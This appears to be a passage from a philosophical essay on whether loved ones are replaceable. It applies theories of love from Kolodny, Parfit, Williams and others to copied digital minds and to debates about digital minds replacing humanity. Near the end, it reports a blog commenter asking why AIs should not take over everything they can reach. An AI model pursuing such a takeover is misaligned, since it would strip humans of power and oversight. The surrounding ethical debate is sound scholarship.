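Niko Kolodny asks readers to imagine waking up to find that their child or closest friend means nothing to them, even though they remember the whole relationship and the other person hasn't changed or done anything wrong. In that position, most people would think something had gone wrong with themselves, as it has with someone who feels no fear in obvious danger. This is a problem for Velleman and Setiya, who hold that love is always optional. Kolodny explains the reaction by arguing that the relationship itself is a reason for love. A father has a reason to love a girl because she is his daughter. "Being one's daughter" is a general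 property, as Frankfurt said reasons must be, but it singles out this girl for this man. A cleverer girl next door is not his daughter, so her cleverness doesn't give him the same reason to love her.

Critics object that Kolodny has the order backwards, since many people form a relationship because they already love each other. Lord argues that if only a relationship can supply reasons for love, an orphaned hermit is unlovable whatever her merits, and a man who falls for a woman at a party does so without good reason. Unrequited love raises the same problem. Bagley's example is Alcibiades, who in the *Symposium* loves Socrates for the beauty he sees in him, although Socrates does not return his love. Kolodny says that without a relationship there is only attraction, but that seems an inadequate description of a man who wants above all to know Socrates and be known by him.

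Bagley points to another weakness. Parents at a school recital love the performance because the performer is their child. A violinist would feel patronised if her husband enjoyed her playing only because she is his wife. She wants him to care about her playing partly because it is good.

Still, Kolodny seems right about Nora. Thirty years of dinners with Tomas give her a reason to care about him that she has for no one else, and it would be strange if she could set that reason aside overnight. Wong's *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* develops a related theory, arguing that theories based on qualities or on personhood cannot explain both why love is selective and why it lasts.

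### Soulmates and old spouses

Lord tries to keep what is right in several of these theories, and begins with two cases about one couple. In the first, Italo and Ifrah are young and as close to soulmates as people get. They find each other completely compelling and want their lives to be intertwined. Ifrah has a sharp wit and great integrity, and Italo's love seems justified by what she in particular is like. In the second case, they have grown old. Ifrah is much as she was, but Italo has become secretive, irritable and reckless, partly from boredom and partly because some of his capacities are declining. It might be permissible for Ifrah's love to fade, but it would be monstrous to tell her that she may not go on loving him. If his youthful traits had been all that justified her love, it would no longer be justified.

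The first case favours the quality view, and the second favours Velleman and Setiya. Lord accounts for both by proposing that everyone has dignity, but that it takes a particular form in each person. Lord compares this to colour, since a red thing is always some exact shade of red, and two red things may be different shades. Similarly, a portrait by Holbein and a garden scene by Renoir may both be graceful, but loving the grace of one does not commit someone to loving the other. Ifrah's wit and integrity are part of the form her dignity takes, so Italo can love her for them. Italo's dignity survives his decline in a different form, so Ifrah can still love him, perhaps for different things.

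This does not yet rule out trading up. Lord imagines Becca, who has a sharper wit and more integrity than Ifrah. To explain why Italo need not leave Ifrah for Becca, Lord appeals to Italo and Ifrah's relationship, but gives it a different role than Kolodny does. The relationship usually strengthens existing reasons for love rather than creating them. Similarly, the last day of an exhibition gives nobody a reason to see a bad show, but it makes the reasons to see a good one more pressing. Everyone has some reason to love Ifrah. Italo's years with her have made his reasons so strong that he is required to love her, unless something as serious as abuse outweighs them.

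Lord's theory handles more cases than its rivals. It explains why the hermit is lovable and why Italo had good reason to fall for Ifrah when they met at a party. But Lord admits that someone else could have Ifrah's particular form of dignity, so that form alone doesn't make her irreplaceable to Italo. Their relationship does, much as in Kolodny's theory. Lord also leaves open how much a relationship strengthens a reason. Lord thinks a man may, and probably should, save his wife rather than three strangers, but offers no theory of the weights that would determine what he should do if the three were his friends.

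### Ada and Eva

So far, "irreplaceable" has covered both how losing the beloved affects the lover and how the lover ought to treat the beloved. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, uses a case about a small child to distinguish these two senses.

Someone offers Ada's parents another child, Eva, in exchange for Ada. Eva has all the qualities they value in Ada and some that Ada lacks, such as being a better sleeper. Ada will go to a family where she will flourish, and she is too young to understand what is going on. If the parents compared the two girls and accepted the offer, we would doubt that they loved Ada.

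The case first brings out the parents' own loss. Kreft compares losing a child with losing a book. A new copy usually makes up for a lost one completely. If the old copy had notes in the margins, a new one makes up for part of the loss, and it is reasonable to be less upset to that extent. But if Ada died and her parents adopted Eva, nobody would expect their grief to shrink in proportion to how many of Ada's qualities Eva had. Loving Eva might make the loss easier to live with, without cancelling it. Other people may agree that nothing can replace Ada, but her death does not injure them as it does her parents.

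The second is what the parents owe Ada. Suppose that, in a moment of confusion or numbness, they accept the deal. When they come to their senses they will be miserable, and Kreft thinks they will also feel guilty towards Ada, even if they learn she is better off. They would feel guilty even if they reversed the decision before anyone moved her. Since Ada came to no harm, the guilt must be about having treated her as replaceable.

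If Nora learned that Tomas had once spent an evening seriously comparing her with a possible replacement, she could fairly resent it, even if he had decided he preferred her. This supports Kreft without relying on guilt, which a sceptic might say proves little because people often feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong.

Kreft argues that the leading theories of love each leave something unexplained. Frankfurt can explain why losing Ada would devastate her parents, but not why they should feel that they had wronged her, since on his view their love is not a response to her worth. Velleman can explain the wrong, because Ada is a person and a person's value cannot be traded for anything else. He has more trouble explaining their grief. On his view, the parents see Ada's value vividly while others only acknowledge it. That would make them like people who witnessed a car crash instead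 of reading about it, but bereaved parents are more like people injured in the crash.

Kreft thinks that Kolodny explains neither. If Ada's parents later have another child, they will again have a relationship just as valuable as the one they lost, so Kreft argues that Kolodny's theory implies they have been compensated. This seems too quick. On Kolodny's view, Ada's father has a reason to care about her because she is his daughter, and having a second daughter gives him another reason without removing the first. The objection works only against someone who thinks that what matters is having some relationship of a valuable kind. Kolodny does have trouble explaining the guilt of parents who change their minds in time, because they have not damaged the relationship or deprived Ada of anything.

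Kreft proposes that to love someone is to want an open-ended "deep conversation" with her as a person, in which each tries to understand how the other sees the world and they develop their views together. The conversation need not involve words, and throwing a baby in the air and catching it can count. On this account, it is wrong to treat the beloved as replaceable because she is a person, and since the lover wants something from her, losing her hurts him in a way it does not hurt others. But many people can hold a deep conversation, and Kreft doubts that there are any special reasons for wanting one with a particular person. The proposal therefore leaves Nozick's puzzle partly unsolved, though Kreft suggests that the explanation may be psychological, for instance that some people are easier for us to read.

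### Better loved ones as compensation

Suppose the planner sends Tomas to live comfortably in a distant town, where Nora can never contact him, and gives her the better friend in return.

On a plain quality view, the offer is fair but a little early, because Nora doesn't yet know the new friend well enough to love him. Once she knows him as well as she knew Tomas, she will have at least as much reason to love him, and the theory gives her no reason to think anything is still missing. The view could avoid making Tomas replaceable only by counting fidelity or his shared past with Nora among his qualities.

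Velleman would say that the offer rests on a confusion, because one person's value cannot substitute for another's. But that is equally true of someone Nora has never met, so it does not explain why losing Tomas is a loss to her in particular. For Setiya, Tomas's humanity gives Nora enough reason to keep putting him first, even though the newcomer is wittier and kinder. If the new friend were human, though, she would make no mistake by loving him instead.

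On Kolodny's theory, Nora's friendship with Tomas gives her a reason to care about him that no other friendship can satisfy. After thirty years of dinners with the new friend, she would have a similar reason to care about that friend, and she could still miss Tomas. Lord would agree and add that respect for Tomas's dignity forbids anyone, whether or not they love him, to treat him as something to exchange. Kreft also thinks the offer wrongs Tomas, and that the new friend could console Nora without compensating her.

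Frankfurt's account explains why Nora would refuse any substitute for Tomas, but only while she loves him. Suppose the planner could also give her a drug that moved her affection to the new friend. She would have good reason to refuse it beforehand. Afterwards, on Frankfurt's view, love would give her no reason to want Tomas back. Kolodny could say that the drug had made her like the person who wakes up one day and feels nothing for her child. Kolodny's verdict seems better, and it matters for any plan that would make people content with replacement by changing what they love.

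So a better friend fully makes up for the loss of Tomas only if Nora has reason to love a set of qualities rather than Tomas himself. Whether the planner must give any weight to her refusal is a separate question. These theories also offer little support for objecting to gradual replacement on behalf of people who do not exist yet. Parents who have a digital child instead of conceiving a human one are not exchanging an Ada for an Eva, because the human child never existed.

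The theories also don't favour human love over digital love. Digital minds could have fine-grained qualities, rational capacities, and long relationships with one another. Only Setiya's theory needs an addition, since digital minds are not human. But he claims that humanity is enough to make someone lovable, so something else could be enough too. If an operator offered Lena a newer edition of the bass singer, with a better voice and a steadier tempo, she could turn it down for the same reasons Nora has for keeping Tomas.

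## Love among minds that can be copied

Lena can turn down an operator who offers her a better singer, but it is harder to say how she should respond if the operator offers a second copy of the singer she already has. Humans who love each other can assume that neither of them has a copy, so it rarely matters whether they love an individual or a kind of person that happens to have only one example. The difference would matter a great deal among digital minds, because an operator could copy a mind, restore it from a backup, merge it with another, or run a hundred instances of it at once.

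### Loving a Mary Smith

Bernard Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, imagines a process that stores all the information in someone's brain and puts it into a new brain in a new body. The process could be repeated to print off several people from one original. Williams describes the result by distinguishing types from tokens, which are individual instances of a type. A room with two Smiths and three Robinsons contains five people if we count tokens, but two if we count types.

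A man could then love one of the Mary Smiths in two ways. He might love her despite her being a Mary Smith, as someone today might love one member of a family who all closely resemble each other. Since the copies have separate experiences, they become less similar over time, and he can feel surer about what he loves in her. Or he might love her just because she is a Mary Smith, in which case he loves the type. Williams compares this to loving an opera. Someone who loves *Figaro* would rather go to a makeshift provincial performance than hear no *Figaro*, and a man who loves the type would rather visit the run-down Mary Smith nearby than see none. He might also start comparing the Mary Smiths as if they were performances.

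Williams thinks that much of what we call loving a person "would begin to crack" if people could be copied. He takes this as a reason to value each human's having one body. He admits that it would be grotesquely misleading to equate loving a person with loving a body, but he finds the alternatives no more attractive. If he is right, love between digital minds faces a problem, because a mind that moves from server to server has no body for another mind to become attached to.

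### One replica at a time

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) agrees that loving a type would be disturbing, but denies that it is the only alternative to loving a body. He borrows from Thomas Nagel the idea of a community in which everyone over thirty uses a machine called a Replicator once a year. It destroys the person's brain and body and makes a youthful replica with all her memories. Nobody makes two replicas of the same person. Parfit imagines moving there and falling in love with Mary Smith, who then uses the machine. He thinks that he would love her replica and that he ought to, by which he means that the best kind of love would continue, not that he would have a moral duty.

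Parfit looks for a good reason to stop loving Mary when a replica replaces her, and finds none. He denies that some deep further fact made Mary who she was, so the replica cannot lack it. He also denies that replication is nearly as bad as death, because Mary's psychological continuity with the replica contains what matters in survival. And he doubts that anyone loves a particular body, because even a purely physical obsession could pass to an identical twin. If the love still stops, it stops for no reason, as only an inferior kind of love does. Mary's twin could not simply take her place, because mutual love involves a shared history, which the replica remembers and the twin does not.

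Moving a digital mind to a new server, or restoring it from a backup made a moment earlier, closely resembles Parfit's case. Restoring it from an older backup would be worse. If the operator restored the bass singer from a copy made a year ago, Lena would remember a quarrel and a reconciliation that he did not. She would still have her friend, but she would lose part of their friendship, as people do when a friend has amnesia.

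Grau objects that a replica has only a simulated history. He thinks Parfit values a shared past only for what it makes possible now and later, whereas love is also a commitment to someone with a particular origin and past. *What Matters in Love* (2018) similarly complains that Parfit did not appreciate how far Williams's claim was about love rather than identity. Questions about love and identity can have different answers. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading a person to a computer preserves the type but not the token, and that even the token may have good reason to accept that loss. A dying woman might reasonably choose uploading on those terms, and her husband might just as reasonably grieve for her afterwards.

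But Grau's objection is stronger for humans than for digital minds. If the bass singer has changed servers every night since he was created, it would be odd to call his past a simulation. Parfit says that if the people in Nagel's community are not strictly persons, they are "series-persons", individuals who each have one continuous history while passing through many bodies. That seems to describe the singer well, and Lena can love him as a particular individual.

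### Two copies of one friend

This changes when two replicas exist at once. In what Parfit calls the Branch-Line Case, a machine on Earth scans a traveller so that another machine on Mars can build his replica. This new scanner is designed to leave his body intact, but it damages his heart, and he will die within days. By video link, the replica promises to finish the traveller's book and help bring up his children. The replica also loves the traveller's wife, and until the traveller dies, both men remember marrying her.

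Suppose Lena and the bass singer, B, have been friends for ten years when the operator copies him into B1 and B2. Both copies remember the choir, the argument about the tempo, and everything Lena has told him in confidence.

If Lena's reasons for loving B are his qualities, she has equal reason to love B1 and B2 on the first day. Díez and Iacona (2021) defend a version of this view for romantic love in *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*. They distinguish reasons that depend on a person's evidence from reasons that depend on the facts. A swimmer who sees a fin has an evidence-based reason to be afraid, even if the fin belongs to a harmless robot. If a real shark is nearby, she has a fact-based reason to be afraid, whether or not she has noticed it. Suppose the Capulets secretly swap Juliet for a replica who has every property that justifies Romeo's love. His evidence about Juliet does not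 automatically justify him in loving the replica, but the facts that justify his love for Juliet are equally true of the replica. Díez and Iacona conclude that loved ones are replaceable in this sense.

They admit that they have no argument against someone who insists that love is unlike fear in this respect. Even without that objection, "replaceable" seems too strong. Their argument shows that Romeo would have good reason to love the replica, but it doesn't remove any of his reasons to love Juliet. Similarly, B2's being as lovable as B1 doesn't make it acceptable to delete either. But if B2 later grows funnier while B1 grows dull, the quality view seems to give Lena more reason to love B2, so the problem of trading up returns.

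If Lena's reasons come from their shared history, the answer depends on how the operator made the copies. Díez and Iacona object that a shared past is just another property that more than one person could have. Alf may love Betty partly because they painted their house together, but it is not obvious that he would love any other woman who had done the same with him. The objection sounds contrived among humans because nobody else shares Alf's whole history with Betty, but B1 and B2 both come from the same ten years with Lena. Grau notes in a footnote that when one person divides into two, both really have the same past. If shared history is what gives Lena reason to love, she then has equal reason to love each of them.

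A defender of the history view might answer differently if B had kept running while a copy started up elsewhere, since one of the two would then have a better claim to have been at the rehearsals. But the operator could instead write both copies to new machines and erase the old one, and then neither would have the better claim. Even so, their histories with Lena would not stay equal. If she saw B1 every week for a year and never saw B2, she would have eleven years of history with B1 and ten with B2.

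The view that Lena loves B himself, the continuing individual, is the least helpful. On this view, her love stays with B as a name stays with its bearer, but B1 and B2 cannot both be B, since they are two different minds. If B1 is B, perhaps because he is still on the original hardware, then B2 is a stranger who believes he is her old friend. If neither is B, Lena should mourn him, which seems excessive when two people who remember her are waiting to talk to her. Parfit thinks that someone who divides is related to each of the resulting people in a way that is about as good as ordinary survival, and Lena would not have mourned if only one of them had woken up.

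Grau defends attachment to individuals as a basic human tendency that needs no further justification. That may be a good defence of Nora, but the tendency developed among people who never divide, so Lena cannot use it to decide which copy to follow. Suppose she chooses B1 because of his hardware, and he becomes cold and irritable while B2 stays as B was. It would be strange for her to ignore this. Díez and Iacona make the same point with a similar case, in which Alf starts spending every night playing video games with his friends. Many people would agree that Betty has a reason to stop loving him, although he is still Alf.

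Lena now has two friendships, unusual only in that they share their first ten years. She could fall out with B1 and stay close to B2, or comfort one of them after the other's death. She cannot have a single friendship with the type they belong to because, as Parfit argues, a type is abstract and cannot love someone, just as the number nine cannot. At most, all the tokens of a type might love her, and then she could have a friendship with each. He adds that as she built a history with each token, she would be drawn away from loving the type.

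Copying B into B1 and B2 could be painful for everyone. Each may remember being Lena's closest friend, and she may have promised B that she would come whenever he needed her. If both need her on the same evening, she cannot choose the one she has known longer, because they share the same past with her.

Merging the copies might not help. Parfit imagines two people growing together into one person who remembers both lives. Their conflicting traits cancel out if they are equally strong, so a Socialist who loves Wagner and a Conservative who hates him would become "a tone-deaf floating voter". Feelings about friends would presumably merge in the same way. If B1 had grown fonder of Lena over the year and B2 had come to dislike her, the merged singer might remember both years and feel little for her.

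### What depends on scarcity

In 2024, Danaher and Nyholm proposed that digital duplicates could make people less scarce. These duplicates are present or near-future systems, such as a chatbot fine-tuned to imitate a particular person. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) summarises the proposal and extends it to relationships. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish two kinds of scarcity. A person is instrumentally scarce because she can serve only so many purposes at once, and duplicates could relieve this by acting for her in many places. She is intrinsically scarce because her identity and experiences are hers alone, and duplicates leave this unchanged. Duplicates might even make time with the original seem more special, but if there were too many, each one could add less value.

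Voinea and colleagues add relational scarcity, the limits on how many relationships a person can maintain and on how deep and good they can be, given the time, thought and emotion they take. Duplicates could ease the limit on number, giving people more of the practical benefits of relationships, such as advice, entertainment and emotional support. An influencer's duplicate could chat with thousands of fans whom the influencer would never have time to meet.

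Voinea and colleagues argue that duplicates do not directly ease the second limit, because they cannot provide a relationship's intrinsic value, which comes from joint projects and intertwined histories that both partners consciously live through. If a man sent his duplicate to talk to his friend Eve, he would not experience the conversation, and Eve would be talking to an imitation. The duplicate could help only indirectly, by handling routine conversations so that he had more time for Eve.

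Voinea and colleagues assume that duplicates are almost certainly not conscious, but B2 is conscious, so Lena would not be talking to an imitation. The other half of their argument still applies. If B1 sent B2 to Lena's birthday party, B1 would miss it and could get only a report or a copied memory afterwards. Copying B gives his friends another person to spend time with, but it gives B1 no more time with them.

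The intrinsic value of friendship also probably doesn't depend on scarcity the way a price does. A rare stamp loses value when someone finds a drawer full of them, but Lena's ten years with B would not become less worthwhile if she learned that fifty copies of him existed. Scarcity matters more to what friends show by their choices, and copying doesn't change that, since each copy can still spend a given evening in only one way.

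### Copying friends in pairs

Copying only B adds little to his friendship with Lena. If she has four free hours a week for him, she still has four after the operator copies him, and she must divide them between B1 and B2 or choose one. B1 and B2 can each make other friends, but so could any two new minds.

Copying Lena and B together is more promising. If the operator made a thousand copies of the pair, each Lena would have her own free hours and her own B. None of the pairs would need the 200 hours that Hall estimates it takes to become good friends. Copying also partly avoids the objection that a factory cannot give new friends a shared past, because the ten years they all remember really happened.

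The ten years of friendship before the copying happened only once, however. A year after it, the thousand pairs would remember a total of 11,000 years of friendship, but only 1,010 would have been lived, ten before the copying and a thousand after it. The earlier years still benefit every pair, because each starts with trust and private jokes that would otherwise have taken a decade to develop. But a planner who counted a thousand ten-year friendships would greatly overestimate how much friendship there had been.

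Hanson expects most emulated minds to be temporary copies, and such copies make the error worse. If the operator ran a thousand copies of B for one afternoon to check accounts, each would remember ten years with Lena but have no time to see her. Their memories would make that society look full of friendship, even though its members spent the afternoon working.

Copying also makes friends interchangeable for a while. On the first morning, the operator could shuffle the thousand pairs, and no Lena would have a reason to mind which B she got. A month later she would, because she and her B would have had conversations that no other pair had. If the operator reset everyone each night, the pairs would never reach that point. Each Lena and the B in front of her could still care about each other, but only for a day, and any other B would have done as well.

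Copying can multiply friendship, provided that the copies live separate lives and have time for each other. It saves the effort of making friends, but each new pair uses as much energy as any other two digital minds, so copying does not improve on the 120-to-1 ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's energy illustration. The copied friendships would also be very alike at first, which matters if variety adds to the value of a population.

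## Whether reasons of love bind those who do not share it

Nora has good reason to refuse a better friend in exchange for Tomas. Opponents of replacement often want to draw a conclusion about the whole species from cases like hers. Written out, their argument might go like this:

1. Nora has a reason to refuse any substitute for Tomas, because she loves him in particular.
2. If anyone has a reason of this kind to refuse a substitute for a person, then everyone has a reason not to replace that person.
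3. Somebody loves every human in this way.
4. So everyone has a reason not to replace any human.
5. No equally strong reason favours putting digital minds in humans' place.
6. So nobody should replace humanity with digital minds.

Most theories of love support the claim about Nora. But the second premise must extend that claim to people who have never met Tomas, such as the planner who controls the town's electricity. The third premise is false of nearly everyone not yet born. The fifth does not take into account that digital minds could have loved ones too.

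### From Nora to the planner

Nora's reason is agent-relative, meaning that she has it because of her own relation to Tomas. Parfit contrasts the aim that children do not starve, which everyone can share, with the aim that *my* children do not starve, which is different for each parent. He also lists another aim that everyone can share, that children are cared for by their own parents. A planner could similarly aim for friends to look after each other, but this would not help Tomas, because the planner could achieve it by creating digital friends who do so.

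Permissions work in the same way. Lange explains in *The Ethics of Partiality* that you may be permitted to give two units of happiness to an old friend instead of five to a stranger, but this does not necessarily permit anyone else to do so. The planner has no old friend in the town, and so lacks this basis for favoring anyone there.

Simon Keller's account of partiality looks more useful to opponents of replacement, because it grounds Nora's reason in Tomas himself. In Zeringue's *Simon Keller's "Partiality"* (2013), a blog post about his book, Keller imagines that your parents, Bill and Mary, have been in a house fire. He says you should rush to comfort them because they are Bill and Mary, who matter as distinct individuals, not simply because they are your parents or you care about them. If Tomas himself is Nora's reason, perhaps the planner has that reason too.

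Um, in *Solving the Puzzle of Partiality*, objects that this cannot explain why anyone should favour a friend, since strangers matter just as much. In an example of Keller's that Um discusses, you have a life preserver and are on the lower level of a pier. Someone on the upper level calls down that a person is drowning, then that it is a good friend of yours, then that it is Donald. Keller thinks you fully grasp your reason only when you hear Donald's name. Um replies that you already had enough reason to throw the life preserver when you heard that a person was drowning. To show anything about partiality, the example would need a second swimmer who is not your friend.

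Keller answers that friendship is an "enabler", a background condition that allows Donald's importance to give you a special reason. Similarly, a promise gives you a reason only if nobody forced you to make it, but the absence of force is not itself your reason for keeping it. Um thinks friendship plays a much bigger part. On either view, the planner is not Tomas's friend, so she lacks the special reason. She has only the reason that any stranger has to help him, and she has the same reason to help everyone else. Lange attributes a similar view to Thomas Hurka, on which love strengthens a general duty to benefit people. The planner would then have the duty only at its ordinary strength.

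Even at ordinary strength, this might favour Tomas while the digital pair do not exist, since the planner cannot yet owe them anything. Shiller would reply that future well-being matters whoever turns out to have it. Nora's love does not settle this dispute about obligations to future beings.

### Respecting an attachment one does not share

Outsiders can have a reason to respect a bond they don't share. Suppose a nurse secretly swaps two healthy babies, knowing that both families are equally kind. She loves neither child, and both will probably flourish, but almost everyone would say she did something wrong. People also don't have to share an attachment to understand it. In Um's example, Jayden gets a toy gorilla from his father, who thought hard about what Jayden would like and worked to afford it. Alice gets an identical one from an anonymous benefactor. Anyone can see why Jayden might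 refuse to trade his gorilla for hers.

The planner therefore has a reason to leave Nora and Tomas together even if she loves neither of them. This reason is better than a reason to avoid upsetting people because, as the nurse's case suggests, it would still apply if Nora never found out about the swap.

The main objection is that respect for attachments gives extra protection to people who are already fortunate. Lange describes a society of three people, A, B and C, in which A and B become friends. They gain the pleasures of friendship and new duties to each other. C loses out whenever A or B can help only one person, and gets fewer favours from them. Philosophers call this the distributive objection to special duties. If the planner protects people because others love them, people without friends will be the first to lose their heating.

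One reply is that friends owe each other more without owing anyone else less. That works only when there is enough for everyone, so it does not help the planner decide whose house to heat when there isn't enough fuel for all of them.

A right would also protect the hermit. If Tomas has a right not to be killed, the planner must respect it whether or not anyone loves him, and she cannot cancel it by producing better friends. Rights can also protect relationships directly. The parents of the swapped babies have a right to raise their own children. Love helps explain why people want such a right, but the parents would have it even if they had not yet grown fond of their children. The right may therefore forbid the swap, whereas love alone would give outsiders reason only to regret it.

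Anyone who relies on rights has to show that people have them. Preston-Roedder (2014), in *A Better World*, examines an argument for this from Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm. Having rights is a valuable moral status, so everyone would be better off if people had them, and this is some evidence that they do. This may seem like wishful thinking, but Preston-Roedder answers that morality gives people the aim of making the world better, so a moral theory defeats itself if its truth would make the world worse. He defends only this form of argument, not the case for any particular right, and he adds that it holds only if other things are equal. A defender of replacement will say that other things are far from equal when the alternative is a vast number of better lives.

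But most people are more confident that killing Tomas would be wrong than they are in any theory about why. The greater difficulty for opponents of replacement is that an argument based on a right not to be killed no longer needs the premise about love.

### When everyone has someone to protect

Perhaps opponents of replacement don't need to persuade an impartial outsider. Humans would probably make the first decisions about replacing humanity, and nearly all of them love somebody. If each has a reason to protect someone, they might be able to act on those reasons together.

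But a hundred people with a hundred different loved ones do not yet have a common aim. Nora's reason to protect Tomas gives her no reason to protect her neighbour's husband, and she might even sacrifice the husband to help Tomas. Parfit argued that common-sense morality, under which people should give priority to those close to them, can be self-defeating in such situations. Preston-Roedder illustrates this with Parfit's example of a poor fishing village. Whatever the others do, each fisherman feeds his own children slightly better by catching as much as he can. If they all do so, the fish run out and everyone's children go hungry, so by following common-sense morality the fishermen leave all their children worse off than if everyone had held back.

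In a more extreme case, two strangers who cannot communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save one of his own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, only two children live, though six could have. Parfit accepts that a loving parent may find it impossible to let his own child die, and he thinks it is better on the whole that parents love their children this much. But he argues that when people can hold back, they ought to stop giving priority to their own once enough others will do the same. In a critical notice of Parfit's book, Adams (1989) reports Parfit's conclusion that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms", unlike consequentialism or the theory that everyone should pursue their own interests.

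Replacement could create a dilemma of this kind. Suppose the planner gives each of a hundred residents a form. Signing it permanently cuts off a stranger's electricity but gives the signer's best friend an extra month of heating, even if someone else's signature cuts him off. Each best friend is the stranger on someone else's form. Signing helps a resident's own friend whatever the others do, but if everyone signs, all the friends freeze after a month. By Parfit's reasoning, the residents should promise one another not to sign. Their separate loves would then support a common rule against forced replacement, even if none of them loves the whole town.

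Partiality is harder to defend in large groups. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka starts from the thought that favouring one's spouse and children seems acceptable, and asks whether favouring one's nation is too. Um suspects that his account of partiality may not extend to fellow citizens. He argues that close friends want each other to enjoy giving as well as receiving, whereas most citizens have never met.

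Parfit's objection is that partiality makes each person's *own* aims go worse, not that it makes such aims go worse overall. So defenders of replacement cannot use his argument to show that human partiality defeats itself merely because a digital world would contain more friendship. If humanity makes way for digital minds, Nora does worse by her friends, however well the digital minds do by theirs. Parfit finds a simpler morality, in which everyone promotes everyone's aims of this kind, more appealing in theory. But he concedes that the argument from self-defeat does not fully support it, because some people's own aims would suffer. In a forced replacement, those people would include almost every living human.

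Agreement within a group doesn't justify everything the group does to outsiders, though. If a hundred families voted unanimously to take a neighbouring village's food, their love for their children would not make it right. The residents' promise can justify refusing the planner's deal, because refusing it wrongs nobody. They would need another justification for harming digital minds that already existed.

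### Preferring one's own without an impartial reason

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not have her family killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She does not look for a reason that binds everyone, and she grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans. In the comments, she says it would be weird to tell others to prefer her family to their own. But she expects people to agree that everyone should be free to prefer their own family, and to share her wish for the species to continue.

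One commenter answers that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another replies that such impulses sabotage people's other goals, but a preference for one's own kind doesn't have to. The first disagrees because he wants happiness in every kind of mind, and a world with no room for sentient AIs would have less happiness.

Both have a point. Nobody asks Nora to justify having dinner with Tomas instead of a stranger, but people would ask her to justify taking the stranger's heating so that she and Tomas could eat in comfort. Panickssery can live by her preference without defending it impartially, but she needs an impartial defence if she wants to use it to decide what others may create, or what happens to digital minds once they exist.

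Michael Slote's defence of "moral autonomy", which Preston-Roedder adapts, supports the view that Panickssery may prefer humans to machines. It would be better for people if morality let them marry someone they love or take up a hobby, even when they could do more good another way, which is some reason to think that morality does let them. People could then go on making friends and having children without proving that this produces the most value. But that permission does not make it wrong for someone else to prefer machines. If Panickssery's neighbour wants a digital child, her preference gives him no reason to change his mind.

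The commenter who suppresses his urge to hurt opponents also suggests that a wise defender of succession might be imagining successors whom humans would love as they love their grandchildren. The commenter would want to meet them first and see whether they gave him the joy he feels when he watches a child play. If they did, many people's attachments would count for the successors as well as against them. Nora would still have her reason to protect Tomas, however lovable the successors were.

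### People whom nobody loves yet

A girl born in 2300 may have devoted parents, but nobody loves her now. If her would-be ancestors decide not to have children, she will never exist. The third premise therefore fails for most of the humans whom gradual replacement would prevent from being born.

One repair is to rely on each generation in turn, since Nora's generation loves its children, who will love theirs, and so on. Whenever someone proposes to kill the humans then alive, some people will have reasons of love to resist. This makes forced replacement objectionable in any century. But if each generation has fewer children than the last, humans could be replaced without anyone ever proposing to kill them.

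Panickssery instead accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next, and compares it to the evolution of humans from apes. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. She says she values everyone in the chain, and values her children for more than the grandchildren they might give her. On this view, parents can reasonably want their line to continue even though they do not yet love their distant descendants.

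However, wanting descendants is not the same as loving a particular person. Nora's reason to protect Tomas depends on his already existing. A couple who hope for a grandchild have no particular child in mind, and an adopted or even a digital grandchild might fulfil their hope. Nor does everyone want descendants. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, opposes replacement, but one commenter on it feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs. He does not expect those humans to be any closer to his present values than the AIs would be. When someone asks whether he would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot, he answers that he does not plan to have children.

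The wish for descendants counts against sterilising people or forbidding them to have children. People who want children would have a complaint of their own, and others can respect their wish as they respect existing families. But Shiller does not propose to stop anyone from having natural children. If people freely choose to have none, their neighbours may be sad but have no reason of love to object on behalf of an unconceived child.

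### Digital minds with friends of their own

The fifth premise is hardest to defend once digital minds exist. Lena loves the bass singer as a particular individual, just as much as Nora loves Tomas. If a human planner wanted to switch the singer off to heat another house, Lena could repeat the first four steps of the argument, changing only the word "human". Her love would give the planner as much reason to spare the singer as Nora's love gives anyone to spare Tomas.

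*Alignment and succession* recommends "a certain territoriality", which allows people to protect themselves and their lineage even if someone has supposedly proved that something else would be better. A commenter asks why AIs should not adopt the same attitude and take over everything they can reach. Limiting the principle to defending what one already has would rule out conquest, but it would also protect what digital minds already had. The commenter adds that humans could gradually lose their power without anyone violating their property rights.

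Humans who want to avoid the conflict could refuse to create digital minds, so that no digital friend would exist to complain. Refusing seems permissible, at least if there is no strong duty to bring better lives into existence, but Shiller's principle asserts that there is such a duty. Love gives people a reason not to endanger those they already love, so it supports refusing if digital minds would be dangerous. If they would be harmless and there were plenty of room, love would give almost no reason not to create them.

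Reasons of love therefore count most strongly against forced replacement, and they are primarily reasons for the friends and relatives of those who would die. Outsiders have a weaker reason to respect these bonds, and rights protect people whom nobody loves. Existing digital minds have the same protection against humans. If replacement is gradual and nobody is forced into it, people may still choose to have human children, but those who choose not to do not wrong anyone on grounds of love.

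## Keeping what is valuable when something better is on offer

The planner loves nobody in the town, so she may ask for a reason to spare it that doesn't depend on anyone's love. Conservatives about value think there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something equally or more valuable could replace it, and many of them think this reason applies to people with no personal tie to the thing. If they are right, the planner has a reason to leave Nora and Tomas's friendship alone, and a similar reason to spare a hermit, a cathedral or the town itself.

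In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when that means giving up something more valuable. Cohen, the view's best-known defender, was a socialist, and he continued to oppose political conservatism because he thought it preserved injustice. His editor, Michael Otsuka, explains in an *Editor's Preface* that Cohen began to make the case after someone proposed that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding.

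### Particular value, personal value and the given

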